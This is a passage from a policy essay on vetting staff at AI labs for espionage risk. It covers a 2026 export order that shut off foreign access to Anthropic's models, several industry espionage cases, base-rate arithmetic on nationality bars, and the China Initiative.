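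The memorandum leaves most practical questions open. Companies may decline the help, and agencies may set up partnerships that do not include vetting. Trump did not specify what the vetting should cover or whether the lab or the government would make the final decision. The memorandum's recipients include the director of the FBI, which investigates espionage inside the United States, but the FBI is not on the list of agencies that must form the partnerships. Trump also did not mention the nationality of lab employees. An agency could use the same power to help a lab clear a Chinese researcher for sensitive work or to advise the lab against hiring one.

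### The order that shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department imposed a bar by other means. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, then its most powerful model, only to approved organisations. Fable 5 was a version for the public, with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking. Soon after its release, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to reveal flaws in software code, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter in a call with administration officials. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, the government then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models for all users. Anthropic replied that the findings were not a serious concern.

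Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The letter required the company to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement covered foreigners working at Anthropic's American offices. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

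Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). He did not explain how the models created that risk. An official told Axios that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had alarmed the administration (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic said other public models could find the same simple flaws.

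The order applied far beyond the countries Lutnick had named, so an engineer from London needed a licence just as one from Beijing did. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". He pointed out, in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China was now keeping the best American models from Britain.

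Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A bar that applied only to employees would have been much easier to carry out, because American employers have to confirm that the people they hire may work in the country. Few people outside the company would have noticed such a bar.

The order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from models that some of them had helped build. There is no public count of how many it affected. Many of the company's roughly 3,000 employees did not know what was going on. According to a New York Times article quoted in longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026), they first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and later that someone had found a serious vulnerability.

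The order is weak evidence that officials considered those employees dangerous. Transformer relates a reported exchange in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the controls meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is accurate, the nationality rule was a quick way to withdraw the models from everybody, and its effect on foreign staff was incidental. The order still set a precedent, because Commerce had shown that it could shut foreign employees out of a lab's models in one evening with a letter to a single company. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

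### Why the order did not cover green-card holders

Anthropic announced that the order covered "any foreign national", which would include employees with green cards, and many news reports repeated the phrase. But Lutnick's letter used a narrower term from export law, "foreign person".

The statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, excludes green-card holders from that term. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* confirms that the order relied on the matching definition in the export regulations, so the order did not apply to green-card holders. Of the three engineers in the earlier example, only Lin would have needed a licence.

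The confusion arises because people often use "foreign national" as a synonym for "foreign person", a habit Boston College notes in its guide to export terms. Lutnick did the same two weeks later when he exempted Anthropic's "foreign national employees" from the licence requirement. Taken literally, his exemption also covered green-card holders who had never needed a licence.

How Anthropic treated its green-card holders in the meantime is less certain. A company facing criminal penalties might have cut off every non-citizen to be safe. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* described a co-founder with a green card as exempt and colleagues without permanent residence as affected, but Anthropic declined to confirm details about individuals.

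### Lawyers' doubts about the order

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one so broad.

The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against diverting goods to foreign military intelligence. The rule names specific countries, so it was an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

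The most serious doubt is about what counts as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export if the user received neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Members of Congress introduced a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power. The Harvard essay makes a similar point about AI. A customer types a question and reads an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or code, so it is hard to call this a release of the technology.

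Commerce could reply that access amounts to a release because it makes distillation possible. The essay's response is that the deemed-export rule does not cover the finished programs that computers run, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them, so the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release either. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

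These objections would do little to protect lab employees in the most sensitive jobs. The essay makes an exception for Anthropic staff who work directly with the weights, because giving a person access to weights probably does release technology. Commerce would have a stronger legal case for a new order covering only foreign employees with that access. A researcher who only queries the model is in much the same legal position as a customer and could make the same arguments.

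### How the government withdrew it

Anthropic's senior staff spent the following two weeks negotiating in Washington. On 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote again to say that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were now in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios noted that it was unclear how the company had dealt with the original security concerns.

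Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff as a group. Axios and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quote a passage from the exemption that includes no test of a person's background and doesn't distinguish between countries, so a Chinese employee regained access on the same terms as a Canadian. The government appears to have readmitted these employees without reviewing them individually, just as it had excluded them without individual review.

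The partial exemption left in place the restrictions on Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards, so for four days foreign employees could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms at any time, but on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing the controls, he lifted them for both models. As Khawam and Schnabel point out, that settled the matter only for those two models. The government could still issue a similar order for any lab's next model.

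In an August letter, five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked the administration whether it would use export controls to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked how it would avoid disrupting access for foreign employees "who are determined not to present a national security risk". That wording implies that someone will assess employees individually, which nobody had done in June.

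The senators supported "serious, technically informed action" against misuse by adversaries, but objected that sudden and secret restrictions make American models look unreliable and push customers towards Chinese ones. They wrote that, after the June order, the share price of one Chinese lab under US trade restrictions roughly doubled. They wanted Congress and the administration to agree on public rules that let companies challenge decisions.

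### What the labs do now

The labs began tightening their own controls well before the June order. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had introduced stricter staff vetting, biometric checks at its offices and tighter limits on who could see sensitive information. OpenAI sped up the work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025 that OpenAI said DeepSeek had built partly by distillation. A person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode had made the company "much more rigorous".

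By November 2026 several labs had recruited people from American intelligence and law enforcement, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It also has a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

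Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, and they may recognise a recruitment attempt that an ordinary personnel department would miss. But hiring them does not give a lab access to government files, so the lab still needs the kind of help that the June memorandum allows.

The labs have also divided up their buildings. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and it separates private meeting rooms from those visitors may use. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures are a physical version of the compartmentalisation that RAND recommends. They restrict people according to the work they do, so a foreign researcher on the team can enter a space that an American executive would need approval to visit.

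It is harder to judge how thorough the vetting is. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has "strict" personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. That could describe anything from a good commercial background check to the long questionnaires and repeated interviews in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard. Much of what the public knows comes from the companies or from unnamed people familiar with their plans. These accounts do not mention any rule based on nationality, but one could still exist. The companies' replies to Grassley and Banks would be the obvious place to check.

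In a filing with the US financial regulator before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic described two insider threats. It said people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. A nationality bar would not stop an applicant who convincingly posed as an American, though a careful identity check might. Checks at hiring cannot reveal pressure that begins later, so to detect it a lab has to keep monitoring its employees, including Americans.

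## Does nationality predict who will spy?

A nationality bar improves security only if citizenship is a useful guide to who will spy. Careful supporters of a bar do not claim that Chinese researchers are disloyal. They claim that Beijing can force even a loyal employee to steal, and their argument has four steps:

1. The Chinese government can compel its citizens to help its intelligence services, both by law and through pressure on their relatives.
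2. Some of the people it compels will steal from the labs they work for.
3. Vetting cannot detect compulsion, because an honest person with a clean record may come under pressure at any time.
4. Labs must therefore decide by citizenship.

Cotton and his fellow senators applied most of this reasoning to the national laboratories. Harris and Harris apply the point about relatives to private labs but reject the conclusion.

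### What the National Intelligence Law requires

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows the intelligence services to ask for that help. Article 28 sets penalties for obstructing them, including up to fifteen days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. The law makes no exception for citizens who live abroad.

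Specialists disagree about what these duties require. Murray Scot Tanner, who studies China's security services, argued in the online journal Lawfare in 2017 that earlier statutes had mainly required citizens to help catch foreign spies, whereas this law could require them to help Chinese spies.

Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School disagrees in his essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*. He thinks foreign commentators have read too much into Article 7. The wording partly supports him. People must help "in accordance with law", another article requires the services to respect human rights, and the penalties are for obstruction, not for refusing a request. It is far from clear that an engineer in San Francisco who ignored a message from the Ministry of State Security would have broken the law.

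Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, doubts that the wording of China's 2017 intelligence law matters much. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had given American regulators a legal opinion that no Chinese statute could force it to spy. Clarke replied in 2019 that no Chinese court would stop the Communist Party or the security services from making demands that the law did not authorise. If he is right, Beijing could pressure people before 2017 and could still do so if it repealed the law.

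Clarke's view supports the claim that Beijing can compel people, but it weakens the case for using citizenship as the test, because a power that does not depend on a statute about citizens may also extend to non-citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, and Chinese people who settle abroad and naturalise there automatically lose their Chinese citizenship. Chen, the naturalised engineer in the earlier example, therefore no longer has a Chinese citizen's duties under Article 7. But his parents still live in Chengdu, where the security services can visit them as easily as they can visit Lin's.

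### Pressure on relatives

China's government uses families to put pressure on people abroad. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China. The organisers had flown his elderly father over to tell him to go back. Human rights groups have also collected many accounts of Chinese police visiting the relatives of Uyghurs and dissidents who speak out overseas.

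In those cases Beijing wanted somebody to return or to keep quiet. Stealing from an AI lab requires much more of the victim, who has to find the right material, copy or memorise it, hand it over secretly and keep working beside the same colleagues, perhaps for years. A frightened person may do this badly, stall, or go to the FBI. There is no public count of how many lab employees have faced such pressure or given in to it.

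The argument holds even if there are few such people, however, because a single researcher on the right team could pass on an idea that saved a rival a great deal of computing power. It is plausible that some people under compulsion will steal, but nobody knows how often it happens.

A lab's policies also influence whether a threatened employee reports the threat. SEAD-4 counts prompt reporting in a person's favour, which gives clearance holders some reason to do it. If a lab removed anyone with vulnerable relatives, an engineer whose mother had just been visited by the police would be better off not reporting it.

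### What vetting can and cannot detect

A background investigation can find out who is exposed to threats, which clearance adjudicators already consider when they weigh foreign ties. Supporters of a nationality-based ban are right that an investigation cannot predict a threat made three years later. But citizenship is only a rough guide to who is exposed. A lab that screens by citizenship would count it against a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Vancouver and would miss an American citizen whose parents and savings are in Shanghai.

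A lab can also detect theft without knowing the motive. Software that raises an alarm when someone copies thousands of files works equally well whether the person is frightened, greedy or angry with a manager. It is of little use against a researcher who explains an idea over dinner. To protect that kind of knowledge, a lab has good reason to compartmentalise its most valuable work and keep people who are exposed to serious pressure away from it. The lab would still need to find out who is exposed, and nationality is only a rough guide to that.

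The fourth step of the argument therefore does not follow from the first three. A lab might still use citizenship as a quick way to screen researchers if it predicted spying well enough.

### Four cases from the AI industry

The clearest case is Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he took more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems, mostly between May 2022 and April 2023. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

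Nothing in the prosecution's account suggests that anyone forced Ding to steal. While he was copying the files, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told the second company's investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. The case is strong evidence that Chinese nationals at American AI companies sometimes steal for China's benefit, but it provides no evidence that they are forced to.

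Google had its first warning in December 2023, when it noticed an upload Ding had made from China. He gave an innocent explanation. The company searched his account history and found the earlier uploads only after it learned, later that month, that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. He had begun copying files about nineteen months before.

In Xuechen Li's case, the alleged beneficiary was an American competitor and no foreign government was involved, so an American engineer might have had the same motive. Li was an early engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which sued him in August 2025. It alleges that he copied confidential files about its Grok models in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of his xAI shares, and then tried to conceal it. xAI says it discovered the copying in a routine review of security logs. These are one company's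 claims in a civil suit. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with a green card, had worked at OpenAI since 2025 and previously at Meta, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he plugged an audio recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where it ran for several days and encrypted what it stored. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that he allegedly used his wife's AI chatbot account to work out how to build a voice-activated recorder.

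In a court filing, prosecutors alleged that the engineer had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026). They also alleged that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left the United States (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). Judge Alex Tse at first held the engineer without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026).

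The allegation of espionage has since weakened. On 24 November Tse granted bail of $1 million, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Alfozan's lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) also gives the prosecutors' reply that their investigation was not over. Alfozan is awaiting trial, and the public does not know why anyone would have planted the recorder or who was meant to hear the recordings.

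The allegations about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that labs use, involve a US citizen. At the end of October 2026, The New York Times reported that Chinese intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang, the company's Taiwanese-born chief executive, through Alice Huang, an executive at a Singapore data-centre company called Megaspeed. Nvidia denied the report (ABC News, *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted*, 2026), and China called the allegations a "groundless" smear (Sorace, *China denies spy plot targeting Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, calls allegations ‘smear’*, 2026). Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had suffered (CBS News, *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang*).

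Jensen Huang resigned in November, and the board reinstated him at President Trump's urging. On 3 December he acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang to the Senate Banking Committee. He testified that he had not known her to be a spy and did not believe he had given her sensitive information, according to the Reuters story *US senators grill Nvidia CEO over affair with alleged Chinese spy* (2026). Reuters could not reach her for comment. *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that lawmakers who had interviewed him privately said he told them she had once had unmonitored access to his computer. The FBI is investigating whether she broke the law that requires foreign agents to register, according to a CBS report relayed in *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026). An investigation is not a charge, and no one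 has shown publicly that any secret reached China through her.

### Would vetting have caught them?

The table below shows what the five measures would have done in each case, with separate rows for a narrow and a broad nationality bar. The entries for Li, Alfozan and Jensen Huang apply only if the allegations are true.

| Measure | Ding (Google) | Li (xAI) | Alfozan (OpenAI) | Jensen Huang (Nvidia) |
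|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's background check | Would have missed it | Would have missed it | Would probably have missed it | Would have missed it |
| Security clearance | Not eligible | Eligible only if a US citizen | Not eligible | Had one, which did not stop the relationship |
| Deemed-export licence | Perhaps needed, if he had no green card | Perhaps needed, if a foreign person | Not needed | Not needed |
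| Bar on Chinese nationals | Excluded | Excluded if a Chinese citizen | Not affected | Not affected |
| Bar on all foreign nationals | Excluded | Excluded unless a US citizen | Excluded | Not affected |
| Graded vetting with continued checks | Fair chance of earlier detection | Little warning before the copying | Some chance, through contact reports | Some chance, through contact reports |

Background checks do badly because they happen before the trouble begins, or at least before there is anything to find. Ding began his start-up work three years into his job at Google. An export licence might have limited what he could see, but officials would have based their decision on a résumé written before he did anything wrong.

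A bar on Chinese nationals would have kept Ding out of Google's restricted systems. It would not have excluded Alfozan, whose country is an American partner and is not on any of the adversary lists in the proposals for the national laboratories. Even a bar on all "foreign persons" would not have excluded him, because he has a green card and so does not count as one. Only a bar on every foreign national would have done so, and it would also have excluded every Canadian and Briton at the company.

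Jensen Huang's case tests the most demanding measure, a security clearance. CNN reported that he held a Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear secrets, from 2019 until as recently as March 2026. He would have needed to renew it in 2024, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Huang held clearance allowing him access to US nuclear secrets until 2026*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it lapsed later, when Huang left Nvidia in November, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026). On either account, Huang held it during much of the relationship, which he dates from the second half of 2024 to early 2026.

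Clearance holders must report close or continuing contact with foreign nationals. According to *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), Huang never reported his relationship with Alice Huang and says officials never warned him about her. He told senators that his lawyers had advised him he did not have to list her on the form. Yet American intelligence had reportedly tracked her contacts with China's main spy agency during the affair. If so, one part of the government had information that another part needed to judge his clearance. A warning to him or to the Energy Department might have solved that problem, but more questions on the form would not have.

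Graded vetting does better in the table partly because it can include duties that continue after hiring. The SL5 Task Force's draft rules on second jobs and foreign contacts would have required Ding to disclose his start-up and Alfozan to disclose his messages about a job in Saudi Arabia. Someone who intends to steal will probably not comply, but if the lab finds a violation, such as an undisclosed company in Beijing, it has grounds to act without first proving theft or deciding whether the employee is a spy.

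These four cases cannot show how often people of any nationality spy. They became public because someone noticed something, and only Ding's has ended in a conviction. But they show that someone who wants a lab's secrets may be after money, a better job or a start-up, and that a bar aimed at Chinese intelligence misses much of what worries the labs.

### What the statistics on spies show

Larger collections of cases give a better idea of whether birthplace matters. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, identified 1,485 spies who operated on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 had unknown birthplaces. Immigrants made up about 60 per cent of the spies, far more than their share of the population.

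Nowrasteh put the annual chance that a foreign-born resident would spy and be found out at 1 in 2.2 million, compared with 1 in 13.1 million for someone born in the United States. Foreign-born people were about six times as likely to appear on his list, and China was among the most common countries of birth on it. This is evidence that birthplace helps somewhat to predict who will spy, and Nowrasteh has no interest in exaggerating the danger from immigrants.

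Several features of the count limit what a lab can take from it:

- Nowrasteh counted birthplace, not citizenship. Many of the foreign-born spies may have been naturalised Americans, whom a nationality bar would have left in place.
- The list includes "espionage-related" crimes such as illegal exports of arms. That helps to explain why Mexico is also among the leading countries of birth.
- The government was the victim in about five-sixths of the cases and private companies in only about a sixth.
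- The rates describe the whole population, including children and farm workers. Applied to a lab with 1,000 foreign-born employees, they would predict one identified spy every 2,200 years. Nobody who works on lab security believes the risk is that small, because intelligence services aim at people with access.

The *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000*, by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists 224 reported incidents and was last updated in 2023. Of the incidents where CSIS could identify who was involved, 49 per cent directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41 per cent involved private Chinese citizens, and 10 per cent involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials.

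Almost half the incidents involved hacking, usually by groups linked to the state, and no hiring rule would affect hackers working from China. Excluding the government employees, about one in five of the remaining cases involved someone who was not Chinese. A bar on Chinese citizens would not have prevented those. The survey is a list of notable incidents that leaves out most smuggling cases and more than a thousand lawsuits over stolen intellectual property.

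Both collections contain only people who were caught or at least publicly identified. If investigators look harder at Chinese scientists, as they did under the Justice Department's China Initiative, they will find a larger share of the Chinese spies than of the others, and the lists will exaggerate the difference. The lists could also understate it, because a researcher who describes a training method to a cousin in Beijing leaves no trace and never appears in a database.

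The CSIS list is also easy to misread because it shows who took part in Chinese espionage, while a lab needs to know how likely a given employee is to spy. Even if every Chinese spy were a Chinese citizen, the fraction of Chinese citizens who spy could still be tiny.

### An invented lab with four spies

A hypothetical lab has 4,000 employees, 1,000 of whom are Chinese nationals. Four employees are spies, and three of those four are Chinese nationals. The example favors the case for a bar, because it makes a Chinese national nine times as likely to be a spy as anyone else at the lab (3 in 1,000 against 1 in 3,000). Even so, 997 of the 1,000 Chinese nationals are not spies.

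Suppose the lab has a check that catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everybody else. If the lab checks all 4,000 employees, it flags an average of 3.2 of the four spies and about 200 of the 3,996 innocent people, or about 203 in all. If it checks only the Chinese nationals, it flags an average of 2.4 spies and about 50 innocent people, or about 52 in all. A bar on Chinese nationals needs no check and removes all 1,000 of them. The fractions in the table are averages over many such labs.

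| Policy | People flagged or removed | Spies among them | Spies left undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone | about 203 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Check only Chinese nationals | about 52 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Bar Chinese nationals | 1,000 | 3 | 1 |

About 1 in 63 of the people the lab flags is a spy when it checks everyone, compared with about 1 in 22 when it checks only Chinese nationals. Using nationality therefore saves the security team a good deal of work. But about 21 out of 22 flags are still false, so a lab that fired everyone it flagged would lose about 50 innocent researchers to remove two or three spies. It has to treat a flag as a reason to investigate further.

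A second check can narrow the list considerably. If the lab rechecked the 203 people with a method that was just as accurate and whose errors were independent of the first, about 13 would remain, including two or three spies. In practice the errors would overlap, because both checks might flag an innocent engineer for unusual travel. The second check would also miss some spies.

Checking everyone leaves slightly fewer spies in place than the bar does, and the lab keeps its Chinese staff, but this result depends on the check's success rate. With four spies at the lab, a universal check leaves fewer in place than the bar only if it catches more than 75 per cent of them. If it catches half, two spies remain, compared with one under the bar, though the bar also removes 997 innocent people. A supporter of the bar who believes that vetting cannot detect compulsion is claiming that the success rate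 is low. No lab has published its success rate, and nobody can calculate one reliably without knowing how many spies the checks missed.

A lab could also use nationality to decide how often to check people, without using it to decide who may work there. William Press, a computational scientist, studied this kind of problem in *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009). Suppose the invented lab audits the devices of one randomly chosen employee at a time, and an audit always exposes a spy. If everyone is equally likely to be chosen, finding any particular spy takes an average of 4,000 audits.

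If the lab audits Chinese nationals nine times as often as others, in line with their ninefold risk, the average is still 4,000 audits. The three Chinese spies are found sooner, after about 1,333 audits each, but the fourth takes about 12,000 because the auditors keep returning to the same innocent Chinese employees. Press showed that the best rule is to audit people in proportion to the square root of their risk. The lab would then audit Chinese nationals three times as often as others, and the average would fall to 3,000. Even if the lab knew the ninefold difference in risk exactly, using nationality would save only a quarter of the audits. A real lab would have to guess the difference, and it would save less if it guessed badly.

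### When the spy service changes its recruits

The arithmetic so far is based on a fixed share of spies in each group. But an intelligence service can respond to a lab's rules by recruiting from whichever group the lab does not check.

Saudi Arabia's recruitment at Twitter shows that a government's spies need not be its own citizens. In the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, prosecutors accused two employees of passing information about the platform's users to the Saudi government. *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* reported that one of them, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi citizen and the other, Ahmad Abouammo, was a US citizen. A bar on Saudi citizens would therefore not have excluded Abouammo. A jury found that he had taken bribes for the information, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying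 for Saudi Arabia*. It convicted him on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent, and acquitted him on five others, according to the list of verdicts in the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

China has recruited Americans too. Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, pleaded guilty in 2010 after taking about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers while he applied for jobs at the State Department and the CIA. In 2025 the Justice Department charged two people with acting as agents for China's Ministry of State Security and alleged that they had helped it try to recruit members of the US military. In a separate case that year, prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China illegally (Justice Department, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence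 Technology*, 2025). That case concerns hardware smuggling, not espionage inside a lab, but a rule about one nationality would only partly disrupt a mixed group like the alleged one.

Suppose the intelligence service targeting the invented lab instead recruits all four of its spies from the 3,000 people who are not Chinese nationals. Barring Chinese nationals would then remove 1,000 innocent people, and checking only Chinese nationals would flag 50 innocent people, but neither would catch a spy. Checking everyone would still flag about 203 people, including three of the four spies, because a spy is equally likely to be caught in either group.

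The best reason to think a bar would achieve something is that the people still allowed into the lab would be harder to recruit. An officer in Beijing cannot easily threaten the parents of an engineer from Ohio, may not share a language with him, and runs a greater risk that he will report the approach. Some operations would therefore fail or never start, leaving somewhat fewer spies than the extreme version of the example suggests. But the lab would have no way of knowing how many remained, and it would have stopped checking the people they worked among.

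## The China Initiative and its results

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a national programme against Chinese espionage. Prosecutors convicted several people who had stolen valuable secrets. They also charged university scientists with fraud over grant paperwork, and some of the best-known of these cases failed. Opponents of vetting by nationality cite the programme as a warning, while some Republicans in Congress want to revive it.

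### What the department set out to do

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the initiative with ten goals. A summary in emails that the US Department of Justice later released under freedom-of-information law lists trade-secret theft first. Prosecutors were to identify the most important thefts, make sure investigators had enough resources, and bring the cases to court promptly. Other goals covered unregistered agents working for Beijing, Chinese investment in American companies, and threats to telecommunications networks.

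One goal concerned "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for researchers in laboratories, universities and defence companies whom China was using to obtain American technology. Officials feared they would pass on small pieces of information that were harmless alone but useful to Beijing in combination. An AI lab's staff would fit the description. In *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*, the journalist Eileen Guo told Kuo that Sessions asked only for a strategy to deal with these researchers.

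Under the initiative, FBI agents investigated and US attorneys around the country prosecuted cases under existing laws, while the Justice Department's National Security Division coordinated the work. Officials counted a case as part of the initiative if it had a "nexus" to China, a term they never defined. In an email, Marc Raimondi, a former department spokesman, compared the arrangement to a ransomware task force, which would count a money-laundering charge against a ransomware gang member as its own. By that logic, the initiative could include a theft of chip designs, a hack by Chinese soldiers and a professor's false tax return. The public list included the case of a Chinese man accused of financing the smuggling of at least 1,500 protected turtles until November 2021, when a spokesman removed it because it had "nothing to do with the PRC".

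### From stolen secrets to grant forms

Universities are a poor place to look for stolen trade secrets, because scientists publish most of what they discover. It is much easier to prosecute a researcher for leaving something off a grant application. If a professor applies for federal money without disclosing a part-time post in Wuhan, prosecutors need only the application, the contract for the post and some evidence that the omission was deliberate.

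Funding agencies looked for the same omissions. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign support. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* that the agency's inquiries had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021, and that 90 per cent of the cases involved money or activities in China. Some of these scientists lost their funding or their jobs, but few faced a criminal investigation.

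Officials had reason to care about such ties because China's talent programmes pay researchers abroad to do some of their work in China, and an undisclosed contract might be the first sign of a technology transfer. A Trump administration report of November 2020, described in ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*, called academia "one of our most vulnerable sectors". But the report also acknowledged that joining a talent programme is not necessarily illegal, and that the Justice Department had won convictions in only three cases involving academics, none for economic espionage.

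Andrew Lelling, who was US attorney for Massachusetts and brought some of the best-known cases, counted these prosecutions as successes even when a suspected spy pleaded guilty only to tax fraud or a false statement. He also thought it useful to frighten scientists into disclosing everything. Guo told Kuo that by late 2021 Lelling believed scientists had understood the warning and prosecutors did not need to charge another two dozen of them. A false statement is weak evidence of spying, though it does show dishonesty. Because prosecutors could count a conviction for one as a victory over Chinese espionage, they had little reason to drop a case when they could not substantiate the suspicion of espionage.

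In July 2021 the Justice Department dropped charges against five Chinese researchers whom it had accused of hiding links to the Chinese army on their visa applications. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021), FBI analysts had written that belonging to the army's civilian service, one of the signs investigators relied on, was an unreliable sign of concealment and "even less of an indicator of technology transfer activity". A lab that screened candidates for old ties to Chinese military universities would be relying on much the same sign.

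### Counting the cases

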